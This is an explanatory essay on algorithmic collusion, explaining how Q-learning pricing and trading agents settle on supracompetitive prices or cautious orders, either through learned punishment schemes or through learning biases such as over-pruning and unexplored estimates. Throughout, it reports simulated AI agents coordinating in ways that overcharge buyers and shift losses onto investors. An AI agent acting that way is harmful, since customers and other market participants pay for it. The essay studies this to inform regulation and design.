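# Harmful coordination among AI agents caused by learning bias, not strategic intent

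## What does it mean for AI agents to coordinate harmfully without intending to?

Harmful coordination among AI agents occurs when several programs, each choosing its own actions and learning from its own results, settle into a joint pattern of behaviour that leaves other people worse off. For example, sellers' pricing programs may all keep prices high, or traders' programs may all hold back from trading on what they know. The pattern can be strategic, with each program responding to the others in a way that makes deviating unprofitable. It can also come from a shared mistake, when every program has wrongly learned that the better action is the worse one. A learning bias is a systematic error of this kind, produced by the way an agent samples its options, updates its estimates or explores.

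Two firms that sell similar products online might let learning programs set their prices, and after long trial and error both programs might settle at a price well above the competitive one. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, whose simulations much later work builds on, set out two possible reasons why neither program cuts its price. The rival's program might respond with cuts of its own, so that undercutting loses money in the end. Or undercutting would be profitable, and the programs have failed to learn this. A customer could not tell which explanation was correct by comparing prices.

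### Measuring the outcome

Whether a price is high depends on what competition would have produced. The usual benchmark is the Nash outcome, the prices at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that the Nash price equals the cost of supply when firms have equal costs and identical products, and is somewhat above cost when products differ. The monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is higher still. Economists call prices or profits above the Nash outcome supracompetitive.

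Calvano and colleagues simulate a market in which two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1, face customers who may buy from either seller or from neither. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt that market and give its Nash price as about 1.473 and its monopoly price as about 1.925. A collusion index then places any observed price on the scale between them:

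price index = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

A price index of zero means competition, and one means a perfect cartel. Calvano and colleagues calculate the same index from profits instead of prices, and the two can differ a good deal. If both sellers charge 1.70, the price index is about 0.50. Each seller then earns about 0.304 per potential customer, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price and 0.337 at the monopoly price, so the profit index is about 0.71. Profit hardly changes with price near the monopoly level, so sellers can get most of a cartel's extra profit while charging well below a cartel's price.

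Regret looks at one agent's choices instead of the market's price. It is the amount per round that the agent would have gained from the best fixed alternative in hindsight. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, writes it, for n rounds, as

regret = (1/n) [ maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ) ]

where uᵢ(a) is what action a would have paid in round i and aᵢ is the action the agent took. Against a rival at 1.70, the best single-round price is about 1.575, which earns 0.321. A seller that sits at 1.70 beside such a rival therefore has a regret of about 0.017 a round.

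The calculation takes the rival's past prices as given and ignores any retaliation that a lower price might have set off. A seller can therefore show regret either because it missed a profitable lower price or because it belongs to a well-enforced cartel. Hartline uses this property to define a seller as competitive if its swap regret vanishes over time. Swap regret is a stricter version of regret that checks, for each price the seller used, whether another price would have done better in those same rounds. A seller who posts a high price fails this test whether it does so in ignorance or by design.

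### How a learning agent comes to hold a price

Most of the pricing experiments use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth and mostly plays the action with the highest estimate. In the simplest form the agent plays a, receives a reward r, and corrects its estimate:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the newest result. If α is 0.15, an estimate of 0.30 becomes 0.285 after a reward of 0.20. Each new result reduces the weight of older ones, which is why Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, call α the forgetting rate. The update changes only the estimate for the action just played. In the version given by Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, all other estimates stay unchanged, however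 out of date they are.

An agent that always played the action that currently looks best would never learn about the others, so designers make it pick an action at random with a small probability ε. When ε is small, the agent corrects its mistakes slowly. With fifteen prices and ε = 0.01, it randomly tries any particular neglected price about once in 1,500 rounds, and each try corrects the estimate by only a fraction α of the error. The rival is also learning, so the estimate may be out of date because the rival has changed its behaviour since the last try. Q-learning is proven to converge to the best policy for a single agent in a stable environment, given enough exploration, but Calvano and colleagues point out that no such general guarantee exists when several learners face one another.

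An agent that runs the simple rule has no memory of past moves. It holds one estimate per price, so it cannot make its price depend on whether a rival has just cut its own. Its price may still drift down after a rival's cut, because its rewards fall and its estimates follow, but this response disappears once learning stops. Calvano and colleagues give their main agents a memory of one round. The estimate becomes Q(s, a), where the state s is the pair of prices in the previous round. The update replaces the reward r with r + δ max Q(s′, a′), which is the current reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The discount factor δ sets how much next round's profit counts today. With fifteen prices, there are 225 states, and each agent has 3,375 estimates to learn. Such an agent can answer a cut with a cut, though it may not have learned to do so.

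### Strategy, and three things called intent

Strategic coordination can be identified by how agents respond when one of them departs from the joint outcome. The others respond in a way that makes the departure unprofitable, which economists call a reward-punishment scheme. In the textbook version, the grim trigger, a seller charges the high price until anyone undercuts it, then charges the Nash price forever.

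In the market above, with δ = 0.95 and both sellers at 1.70, keeping that price for ever is worth 0.304/0.05, or about 6.08. Undercutting a grim-trigger rival yields 0.321 once and the Nash profit of 0.223 in every later period, which is worth 0.321 + 0.95 × 0.223/0.05, or about 4.56, so the seller does better by staying at 1.70. If the rival instead charges 1.70 whatever happens, undercutting for ever is worth 0.321/0.05, or about 6.42, and a seller that stays at 1.70 gives up profit. When both sellers stay at 1.70, the two markets differ only in how the rival would respond to a price cut that never happens.

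Because algorithms are neither tempted nor deterred, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso prefer to ask whether the policy an algorithm settles on is the best response to its partner. They also take two requirements for a punishment scheme from the theory of repeated games. The scheme must respond to departures from a particular path of play in a way that makes them unprofitable, and carrying out the punishment must itself be worthwhile, because otherwise the threat is not credible.

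The word "intent" is ambiguous in this field because it can refer to the program, its developer or the firm that deploys it. For the program, the nearest thing to intent is a contingent strategy, a rule that sustains the joint outcome by responding when others depart from it. Researchers can test for such a strategy by experiment. The developer may not have intended the strategy that a program learns. Calvano and colleagues reported that their agents learned to punish price cuts, although nobody had designed or instructed them to collude, and Hartline notes that a search of such an agent's source code would reveal no intent to collude. The deploying firm's knowledge is a separate question from the developer's purpose. In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, Harrington (2024) distinguishes the company that develops a pricing algorithm from the firms that adopt it; private lawsuits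 have accused both of unlawful agreement. A firm might buy its program in good faith, notice after a year that the program never tries a lower price, and leave it running because profits are good. The firm would then know about the program's behavior, even though the program had no contingent strategy and was not designed to collude.

Dou and colleagues describe their simulated traders as colluding "without agreement, communication, or intent". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, a comment for Bloomberg Law, objects that collusion means having a secret agreement, so collusion without agreement is a contradiction. This seems right as a matter of ordinary usage. Even the OECD's definition of tacit collusion, quoted by Bichler and colleagues, which requires no agreement, describes competitors as "recognizing their mutual interdependence", and a program that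 keeps one number per price does not recognise this. The law is less settled, and an article published by the American Antitrust Institute (2025) finds no consensus on whether existing antitrust law can address collusion by autonomous algorithms. But Brown's objection is about the word, and customers may be overpaying whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

### Errors that nothing corrects

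A learning agent can keep a mistaken estimate permanently once it stops exploring. Suppose a seller's agent tried a price of 1.575 a few times early on, when its rival happened to be pricing very low, and estimated that this price would bring 0.25. Its estimate for 1.70 is 0.304, which is accurate. The agent therefore keeps playing 1.70 and observing 0.304, and it never learns that 1.575 would now bring 0.321.

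Game theory calls this condition a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the opponents, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actual play reveals. The beliefs may be false about what would follow a move that nobody makes. A Nash equilibrium requires each strategy to be a best response to the opponents' actual strategies, including their responses to untried moves. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, but the reverse is not always true.

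The stuck seller fits this idea only with an adjustment. Levine and Fudenberg's players hold beliefs about their opponents, whereas a Q-learning agent has no beliefs about anybody, only a number attached to each action. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, remark that learners who track only the rewards of their actions can behave very similarly. A closer match is the experience-based equilibrium of Fershtman and Pakes (2011), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, which works directly with estimated values and imposes three conditions:

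- Play keeps returning to a certain set of situations and never leaves it.
- In every situation the agent takes the action that its estimates rank highest.
- Within that set, the estimates agree with the returns that play really delivers on average.

Estimates of outcomes outside the set can be wrong, as long as they do not repeatedly lead the agent to those outcomes. Dou and colleagues use both concepts to describe traders that all undervalue aggressive trading, and call the result collusion through "artificial stupidity". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also interpret the settled behavior of pricing agents as a self-confirming equilibrium, though they do not prove that it is one.

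These states last because the agents' false beliefs keep them from trying the actions that would prove those beliefs wrong. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a government that holds a false theory. If the theory leads it to adopt a bad policy, it soon sees the consequences, but if the theory keeps it from trying a good policy, it gets no evidence of its error. Correcting the error requires enough experimentation with the untried action, and in the models they review, play cannot settle on a non-Nash outcome if experimentation continues indefinitely. Designers of pricing agents, however, commonly let ε, the probability of a random action, shrink towards zero so that behaviour can settle. In the main runs of Calvano and colleagues, random exploration updates each estimate about 20 times on average over the agent's life. After that, the agent stops trying actions that look inferior,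 so it doesn't find out if it has underestimated them.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

The two explanations for high prices are now called genuine and spurious collusion, terms introduced in *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023). Collusion is genuine when a reward-punishment scheme keeps prices high, and spurious when prices stay high because the agents are missing an opportunity to earn more. Collusion is most clearly spurious when no such scheme could work. Agents without memory cannot react to a price cut, and agents with a discount factor near zero give almost no weight to later punishment. Competitive pricing is the only equilibrium in either setting, so prices that stay well above the competitive level must reflect a failure to optimise.

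Patient agents with memory are harder to classify. Calvano and colleagues call their collusion genuine when the agents have learned through random exploration. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute this because they found that a one-round price cut loses money against such agents, while the best-planned departure from the joint outcome would make money. On their account, the same pair of agents is colluding genuinely with respect to the one-round cut and spuriously with respect to the best-planned departure. If the definition depends on whether leaving the joint outcome would be profitable, the best-planned departure is surely the right test.

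The distinction makes no difference to outsiders, because the harm to them depends only on the price. In the example market, a price of 1.70 instead of 1.473 costs each buyer about 15% more and reduces the share of potential customers who buy from either seller from 94% to 87%. The spurious kind may also persist because firms don't notice it. Two sellers stuck at 1.70 each earn 0.304 per round, compared with 0.223 under competition. Either could earn 0.017 more at a different price, but neither has tried it, so the shortfall doesn't appear in their accounts. Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020 that firms would quickly dismiss algorithms that grossly fail to optimise. That may hold for an agent that does visibly worse than its rivals, but here both sellers earn the same.

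The cause of a high price matters to anyone who wants to lower it. If agents overprice because of a learning error, they need better information, such as more trials of neglected prices or feedback on what other prices would have earned. The same remedy may do little if agents keep prices high by punishing those that undercut them. In 2023 simulations by Calvano and colleagues, random exploration brought memoryless agents down to the lowest available price above cost, or at most one step over it. Patient agents with memory explored in the same way but ended with more than 80% of monopoly profits. Penalties for retaliation, in turn, don't help where no agent retaliates. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso write that "only an agent that carries a rule can be deterred", though an authority can still monitor prices in such a market.

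## How do trading agents end up holding back together after chance losses?

In the trading market that Dou and colleagues simulated, both punishment and shared error occur, depending largely on the amount of random trading. When there is little random trading, the programs learn to answer an oversized order with oversized orders of their own. When there is a lot, they ignore each other, but each gives up its better orders after chance losses. Because both programs do this, both earn more than they would in competition.

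### The market

A new asset trades in every period and expires at the end of it, much like an option on its last day. Its final value v is random, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.94. Four groups take part:

- Informed speculators, two in the main runs, know v in advance and decide how much to buy or sell. These are the learning programs.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. Their combined order u averages zero and has standard deviation σ.
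- Information-insensitive investors look only at the price. They buy when it is below 1 and sell when it is above, and a parameter ξ sets how strongly they respond.
- A market maker sees the total order from the first two groups but not who placed it. It sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the cost of mispricing the asset.

When ξ is large, the information-insensitive investors absorb nearly all the orders, and the price comes out very close to

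p = 1 + λ(x₁ + x₂ + u), with λ = 1/ξ

where x₁ and x₂ are the informed traders' orders. In the main runs ξ is 500, so buying one unit raises the price by 0.002. Writing d for v − 1, the first trader's profit is

(v − p)x₁ = [d − λ(x₁ + x₂ + u)]x₁

A larger order earns the margin v − p on more units, but it also pushes the price towards v and shrinks the margin for both traders. In the Nash outcome each trader orders d/(3λ), while a cartel that maximised joint profit would have each order d/(4λ). If v is one standard deviation above its mean, these orders are about 156 and 117 units. Trading aggressively means ordering near the Nash amount, and trading cautiously means ordering near the cartel amount.

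Each program learns by Q-learning, using only the asset's value, the previous period's value and price, and its own profit.

### How one bad draw removes a good action

Noise traders hurt an informed trader when they trade in the same direction, because they move the price against it. In the formula, this loss is λux, which grows in proportion to the trader's own order x. Chance therefore changes the profit on aggressive orders more, for better or worse. With σ at 100, a typical order from the noise traders changes the profit on 156 units by about 31, and on 117 units by about 23.

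Suppose a program buys aggressively and the noise traders buy heavily too. The price jumps, the program makes a loss, and it lowers its estimate for the aggressive order. If that estimate falls below the one for a cautious order, the program stops placing the aggressive order, so nothing updates the low estimate. Had the noise traders sold instead, the program would have made an unusually large profit and raised its estimate too far. It would have kept placing the order, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. Only the underestimates therefore persist, and Dou and colleagues call the result over-pruning.

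A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Caution always pays 1. Aggression pays 11.5 or −8.5 with equal chance, so it averages 1.5 and is the better choice. The agent starts with correct estimates of both. After one bad draw, its estimate for aggression becomes

- with α = 0.1: 1.5 + 0.1 × (−8.5 − 1.5) = 0.5
- with α = 0.01: 1.5 + 0.01 × (−8.5 − 1.5) = 1.4

At the higher learning rate, the agent now ranks aggression below caution and stops choosing it. A good first draw would have delayed this by raising the estimate to 2.5. One bad draw after that would lower it to 1.4, and a second would lower it to about 0.4. At the lower rate, the agent keeps playing aggressively, and six bad draws in a row would be needed to bring the estimate below 1.

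Over many rounds, the lower learning rate helps less than this suggests. If the agent picks at random in 1% of rounds, it tries a neglected action about once in 200 rounds but updates a favoured one almost every round. A spell of underestimation therefore lasts about 200 times as long as a spell of overestimation with the same number of updates. In the long run, the toy agent ranks aggression first in under 1% of rounds when α is 0.1, under 2% when α is 0.01, and a little over a quarter when α is 0.001. It gets the ranking right almost always only when α is down to about 0.0001. If exploration fades out, as it does in the simulated market, the agent will most likely get stuck in one of the long cautious spells.

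The effect does not depend on financial markets. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, study an agent that explores in the same way as the toy agent. When two actions have the same average reward, under a wide range of conditions the agent eventually chooses the less variable one with probability approaching one. It can also prefer the less variable action for a time when the riskier one has a strictly higher average reward. The agent behaves as if it were risk-averse, although nobody programmed it to be.

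### Why caution pays when both traders share it

An agent that wrongly avoids its best action should lose money, and a single over-cautious trader does. The formulas above give each trader's average profit per period in the main market when "cautious" means the cartel order and "aggressive" means the Nash order:

| Orders | Trader 1 | Trader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 49 | 49 |
| Trader 1 cautious, trader 2 aggressive | 46 | 61 |
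| Both cautious | 55 | 55 |

When both traders are aggressive, each earns 49. If one becomes cautious, its profit falls by 3, to 46. If its rival then becomes cautious too, the first trader's profit rises by 9, to 55, because the rival's smaller order leaves the price further from v and the first trader earns a wider margin on every unit. Either program could then raise its profit to 61 by trading aggressively, but its estimate of what the aggressive order would earn is too low.

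The gain arises only when both traders err in the same direction. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of the field, therefore calls the mechanism collusion through "homogenized learning biases".

### The experiment

Dou and colleagues let each program choose among fifteen order sizes, from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the Nash order. With 31 levels for the previous price and ten each for the previous and current values, a program has 3,100 states and must learn 46,500 estimates, one for each order size in each state. The main runs use a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.95. The programs start by choosing almost entirely at random, and their exploration decays towards zero. The economists ran each setting 1,000 times and ended a run only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

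Random choice alone produces about 1.3 million trials of each order size, or about 430 per estimate on average, compared with about 20 in the main pricing runs of Calvano and colleagues. So a shortage of trials can't be the whole reason for over-pruning. The fixed learning rate seems to matter more. With α at 0.01, an estimate reflects roughly its last hundred results, however many came before, and a hundred noisy results are too few to reliably rank fifteen orders whose average profits differ by a few units.

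The outcome measure is again the profit index. Two traders in a cartel earn only 12.5% more than two competing traders, so a high index can reflect a modest increase in profit.

Average profits are high when the noise level σ is very low, fall as σ rises, and then climb again. Up to a σ of about 3, nearly all the collusion depends on punishment. Above about 20, nearly all of it comes from over-pruning. Between those values, the runs are a mix of the two.

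### Calm markets: punishment through the price

An informed trader cannot see its rival's orders, but it can see the last price. In a price-trigger strategy, traders order cautiously as long as the price stays near the level expected when they all do so. If the price moves too far from that level, they trade aggressively for a while, which cuts everyone's profits. When noise is low, such a move is good evidence that somebody ordered too much.

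With σ at 0.1, the profit index averaged about 0.75, meaning profits were about 10% above the Nash level. To see what kept profits there, the economists waited until learning had finished and then shocked the price with unexpected noise orders of different sizes. A shock of 0.25% of a normal informed order produced no reaction on average. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led the programs to trade more aggressively in the next period, and by similar amounts. This is how a trigger works, with the response depending on whether the price crosses a threshold and hardly at all on how far past it the price goes. A weaker response followed in the period after.

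In another test, the researchers forced one program to over-order for a single period. It gained and its rival lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and lost money. The most direct evidence came from hiding the previous price from the programs. They could then no longer learn to punish, and the index fell to zero. Since the low-noise market was otherwise the same, this shows that these programs can find the competitive outcome when luck does not distort what they learn.

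The programs learn this strategy from their own trading results, without being taught it and with little that resembles planning. During early exploration, aggressive orders look best. As the programs choose at random less often, both therefore trade aggressively, prices move strongly with the asset's value, and profits fall to the Nash level. The estimates for aggressive orders fall too, in every state, including states where the last price moved only moderately. In those states they eventually drop below the estimates for cautious orders, and both programs turn cautious. Joint caution keeps the next price moderate, so the programs return to the same kind of state, earn well and raise their estimates for caution further. After a large price move, however, aggressive orders still rank first, so the punishment is a remnant of the programs' earlier competition.

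Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' final behaviour does not meet the full game-theoretic standard for a credible threat, though their numerical tests suggest that no small change of strategy would increase an agent's profit. More noise weakens the coordination, because random orders trigger punishments by accident and hide real deviations. With σ at 100, a typical random order moves the price by 0.2, while one trader's switch from cautious to aggressive trading moves it by only about 0.08.

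### Noisy markets: no response at all

At that noise level the programs still earned more than the Nash profit, but this time the same tests showed no reaction to a price shock. When the economists forced one program to over-order, it again gained at its rival's expense. It returned to its usual order in the next period, although the rival had not changed its behaviour. The program could have kept exploiting its rival indefinitely but did not, so deterrence cannot explain the high profits.

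Two traders that picked order sizes at random would score about 0.68 on the index, because all fifteen available sizes lie close to or between the cartel and Nash amounts. An index of 0.6 or 0.7 in a noisy market could therefore come from programs that had learned almost nothing about order size. That would also be a learning failure, but it would not show that the programs had abandoned aggressive orders in particular.

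The results for different learning rates are more convincing on this point. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues report a high-noise profit index of only 0.1 to 0.2 at the lowest learning rate they tried, and 0.8 to 0.9 at the highest. Slow learners therefore come close to competing in the same noisy market where fast learners' profits exceed what random choice would produce, which suggests that the fast learners really do lean towards caution. Changing how quickly exploration fades made little difference, as expected if the agents' short memory is the main problem.

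Other comparisons fit a simple formula. In the theoretical part of the paper, the economists represent over-pruning as an imaginary dislike of noise, which reduces the profit a trader perceives by (ς/2)χ²σ². Here χ is the trader's order per unit of d, and ς is the strength of the dislike. If the variance of v is 1 and there are n traders, each then orders

x = d / [λ(n + 1 + k)], with k = ςσ²/λ

The formula gives the Nash order when k is 0 and, with two traders, exactly the cartel order when k is 1. More noise raises k and moves the traders towards the cartel order, which matches the right-hand side of the U. The discount factor is not in the formula, and varying it from 0.05 to 0.95 barely changed the index in the noisy simulations. But in the calm market, a higher discount factor raised the index, as expected when punishment keeps profits up.

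The two versions of the paper give opposite results for how the profit index changes when more informed traders join a noisy market. In the March version, Dou and colleagues wrote that the index rises as the number of informed traders goes from two to nine. In the July version, the latest, they report that it falls, and they prove that it also falls in the theoretical model. The formula supports the July result. If k stays at 0.5, the index is about 0.82 with two traders, 0.56 with three and 0.35 with five, because the same amount of timidity has less effect when it has to offset competition from more traders.

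Dou and colleagues also found the unresponsive pattern in markets with few information-insensitive investors, whatever the noise level. They argue that a market maker with few such investors to serve concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders must then trade cautiously to hide what they know, and prices reveal too little about anyone's orders to support a trigger. The theory seems sound, but the simulation may not test it. The runs set ξ to 5, at which the market maker's guess about the asset's value still has a weight of only about 0.4% in the price. The bigger change is in λ, which rises from 0.002 to 0.2, so every random order moves the price a hundred times as far. A σ of 0.1 in this market is therefore about as disruptive as a σ of 10 in the main one, and the result may simply be another case of noise preventing the trigger from working.

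### The damage, and who pays for it

Both kinds of collusion made the market work worse on all three of the paper's measures. Prices reflected less of what informed traders knew, the average gap between price and value grew, and liquidity fell. Liquidity here means how little the market maker's inventory changes when noise traders place an order.

Holding back can increase pricing error proportionally more than it increases the traders' profits. When two traders compete in the main market, the price moves on average about 67% of the way from 1 to the asset's true value. If they order equally and reach a profit index of 0.75, it moves about 58% of the way. The average pricing error is then 25% larger than under competition, while the traders' profits are only about 9% higher.

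The simulated profits and losses per period, with ξ at 500, were:

| Noise σ | Each informed trader | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

The market maker roughly breaks even throughout. These are total losses from trading against better-informed opponents, and most of them would occur under competition too. Noise traders lose because their own orders move the price against them, by λσ² on average, which is 20 when σ is 100 and 125 when σ is 250. This loss is the same whether or not the informed traders compete. The extra cost of collusion in this market therefore falls on the information-insensitive investors, such as pension funds hedging short-term risks and private investors who trade on price charts. With σ at 100, they lose 88, compared with about 78 under competition.

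Noise traders bear a larger share of the losses when ξ is 5, but the paper's two versions disagree on the amount. With σ at 2, each informed trader earns about 0.54. The July version assigns the whole matching loss of 1.08 to noise traders. The March version put their loss at 0.8, which equals λσ², and the rest would fall on the information-insensitive investors.

### How far the result reaches

The simulated programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. That is eight months to nearly 1,600 years at one trade a second, or six hours to 19 months at one trade a millisecond, and the market would have to stay the same throughout. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. That solves the time problem, but in their experiment the two programs learn against each other. A fund training alone would have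 to simulate its rivals, and two funds might simulate them differently.

Evidence from real trading is scarce. In slides for a 2026 European Central Bank forum, Goldstein says data limitations make empirical analysis hard, and gives this as a reason for experimenting on algorithms instead.

The programs are also simple tables of estimates, whereas more advanced systems use neural networks to generalise from one situation to another. Collusive outcomes also occur with neural networks in at least one setting. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), pairs of deep-learning traders each had 100 units to trade in ten steps, and each trader's orders worsened the price for both. All ten pairs ended with lower costs than in the Nash benchmark, though higher than under full cooperation. But the experiment made random price movements negligible to isolate the traders' reactions, so it cannot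 show whether deep learners over-prune after bad luck. Dou and colleagues have since studied traders that plan ahead.

Noise from learning can also hurt the traders. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) put deep-learning investors into a market calibrated to realistic returns and compared them with a fully informed, rational benchmark. The investors learned broadly correct behaviour but fell short of the benchmark when many of them learned at once. Each investor's exploration added noise to the others' results, which lowered trading profits, liquidity and efficiency.

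## Why do pricing agents fail to learn that a lower price would pay?

The traders that Dou and colleagues simulated gave up good orders because random trading by others distorted their results. Pricing agents can make the same mistake even when demand never varies. The profit from a price depends on what the rival is charging, so an agent that tries a good price when the rival's price keeps profit low may never try it again.

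*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) shows this in a market small enough to work through by hand. Two sellers offer identical goods at a unit cost of 2 and choose among a hundred prices about 0.1 apart. In each round, buyers want one unit in total and will pay up to 10 for it. They all go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. Competition would bring the price down to 2.03 or 2.13, the first two steps above cost, and a monopolist would charge 10.

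If both sellers charge 8, each sells half a unit and earns 3. If one seller cut its price to 7.9, it would win every buyer and earn 5.9. The sellers' programs nevertheless often stay at prices like 8 because of which estimates they update.

### Updating one price or all of them

Both designs in the experiment are memoryless and always charge the price with the highest estimate. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, set out the two rules side by side. If a seller charges p while its rival charges p′, asynchronous updating follows the ordinary Q-learning rule and changes a single estimate:

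Q(p) ← απ(p, p′) + (1 − α)Q(p)

where π(p, p′) is the profit the seller has just earned. Synchronous updating makes the same kind of correction for every price x that the seller could have charged:

Q(x) ← απᵉ(x, p′) + (1 − α)Q(x)

Here πᵉ(x, p′) is the profit the seller calculates it would have earned by charging x against the rival's actual price. In the version that Asker and colleagues call perfect, this calculation is exact, which requires the seller to see the rival's price and know both demand and its own costs.

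Suppose an asynchronous seller starts with an estimate of 15 for the price 7.9, and happens to try it only when the rival is cheaper. It sells nothing, and with α at 0.1, each such round cuts the estimate by a tenth. After 16 such rounds, the estimate is about 2.8. If both sellers later charge 8 and earn 3 each, 7.9 looks slightly worse than 8, so the seller does not go back to it.

A synchronous seller in the same position would correct the error without ever charging 7.9. After each round at 8, its estimate for 7.9 moves towards 5.9. Even if that estimate had fallen to zero, it would pass 3 after seven rounds, and the seller would undercut.

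### When a high price becomes permanent

Two asynchronous sellers that do not explore at random will stay at a shared price p* for ever if two conditions hold:

- Both agents' estimates rank p* first.
- The profit each earns when both charge p* is at least as high as every other estimate that either agent holds.

As the sellers repeat p*, their estimates for it move towards the profit they really earn, while their estimates for other prices stay the same. Under the second condition, none of those other estimates is higher than that profit. A price of 8 is therefore a resting point whenever the estimates for all other prices are below 3, regardless of what those prices would really earn.

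These conditions also suggest why the sellers tend to stop at high prices. Asker and colleagues draw the starting estimates at random between 10 and 20, although no price can earn more than 8. Whatever price an agent charges at first earns less than expected, so the agent lowers that estimate and moves to the price that now ranks highest. All hundred estimates fall roughly together. A shared price of 10 pays each seller 4, so the sellers can stay there once their other estimates have fallen to 4. They can stay at a shared price of 8 once the other estimates reach 3, but at 2.13 only once the others are below about 0.065. As the estimates fall, the sellers can therefore get stuck at high prices before they can get stuck at low ones. They must also choose the same price in the same round, which is why they do not all stop at 10.

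In one run that the economists follow step by step, the first seller's price did not earn more than its estimate until period 1,119. The sellers matched prices 22 times before a match held, at 8.89 in period 1,645. This timing is roughly what we would expect, because an estimate of 15 takes about 14 rounds without a sale to fall to 3.45, the profit from sharing the market at 8.89, so a hundred estimates take about 1,400 rounds. By then, cutting the price one step below 8.89 would have earned about 6.8, nearly twice the profit from sharing the market.

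In all 100 runs, the asynchronous sellers settled well above the competitive price. The median price was 8.34, or about 0.79 on the price index, and the lowest was 5.06. Prices tended to rise as learning went on, and by period 4,600 they had stopped changing in every run. With perfect synchronous updating, all 100 runs reached a price of 2.13 after about 105 periods.

None of the price rise can come from punishment, because these agents ignore future profits and keep no record of past prices.

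Asker and colleagues also prove a more general result for agents that ignore the future. Perfect synchronous sellers can settle only at a Nash outcome, because anywhere else their estimates would approach the true profits against the rival's price, and a better price would eventually rank first. Asynchronous sellers have some chance of ending at any price on the list if their starting estimates vary enough. The proof for asynchronous sellers uses starting estimates that already meet the two conditions above, so it shows only that lock-in is possible. The evidence on how often it happens comes from the simulations.

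### Agents that value the future

In a second set of experiments, the sellers remembered the previous round's prices and used a discount factor of 0.95. Asker and colleagues cut the list to 25 prices to keep the number of estimates manageable, so the highest competitive price was about 2.51. The median price was 10, the monopoly price, under asynchronous updating and 6.25 under synchronous updating, which no longer produced competitive prices.

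A synchronous agent can calculate what a price cut would have earned in the current round, but it relies on a stored estimate, V, for the value of what would have followed, because play never reaches that situation. Suppose both sellers charge 6.25, which earns each about 2.13 a round and is worth about 42.5 if it continues forever, with a discount factor of 0.95. Cutting to the next price down, 5.84, would earn 3.84 at once. The agent still ranks the cut lower if V is below about 40.7, because 3.84 + 0.95V is then less than 42.5. When V is that low, the agent cannot tell whether the rival really would retaliate or the estimate is left over from early play and was never corrected.

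To see how much of the price rise depends on reacting to past prices, Asker and colleagues took these abilities away from the asynchronous sellers:

| Asynchronous sellers | Median price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Remember last round's prices and value the future | 10 | 1.00 |
| Remember last round's prices but ignore the future | 8.75 | 0.83 |
| Neither remember nor value the future | 8.34 | 0.78 |

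Nearly four fifths of the price rise remains among sellers that cannot react to past prices. High prices among the patient sellers are therefore weak evidence of punishment, since most of the rise appears without it. But the patient sellers might still hold their price of 10 by punishment alone, without the learning error that keeps the simpler sellers at 8.34, so four fifths of their price rise cannot be attributed to that error.

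The prices agents settle on also depend on which partner they learned with. In a test with fifteen possible prices, the original pairs of patient asynchronous sellers averaged 9.08. When Asker and colleagues paired sellers from different training runs and switched learning off, prices averaged about 4.7 over the first 10,000 rounds. With learning on, they averaged between 4.8 and 6.3, depending on whether demand also changed. All of these averages are still above the competitive level of at most 2.57. A firm that trained its program in simulation would be more likely to face an unfamiliar rival than the program's old partner, and training in a live market would be slow. With 25 possible prices, the patient asynchronous sellers needed about four million rounds to settle, which would take nearly four years at one price every 30 seconds.

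### Where the estimates start

Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that the high prices of memoryless or impatient sellers come from one particular way of exploring. Asker and colleagues relied on optimistic starting values, which make an agent try each price until its estimate of that price's value has come down. Calvano and colleagues compared this with random exploration in a similar market with fifteen possible prices, a unit cost of 1 and buyers who pay up to 2. With optimistic starting values, memoryless sellers again ended up charging well above cost, and so did impatient sellers, which had memory but gave almost no weight to the future. Random exploration brings memoryless sellers' prices down to about cost, and it did the same for the impatient sellers.

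Their randomly exploring agents started from neutral estimates, set at what each price would earn on average against a rival choosing at random. Random exploration can also be combined with optimistic starting values, and the more weight random exploration has, the closer prices come to cost. Consistent with this, Asker and colleagues found that adding random trials to optimistic starting values brought prices part of the way down to cost. At a constant rate of random exploration, lowering the starting values also lowers the final price.

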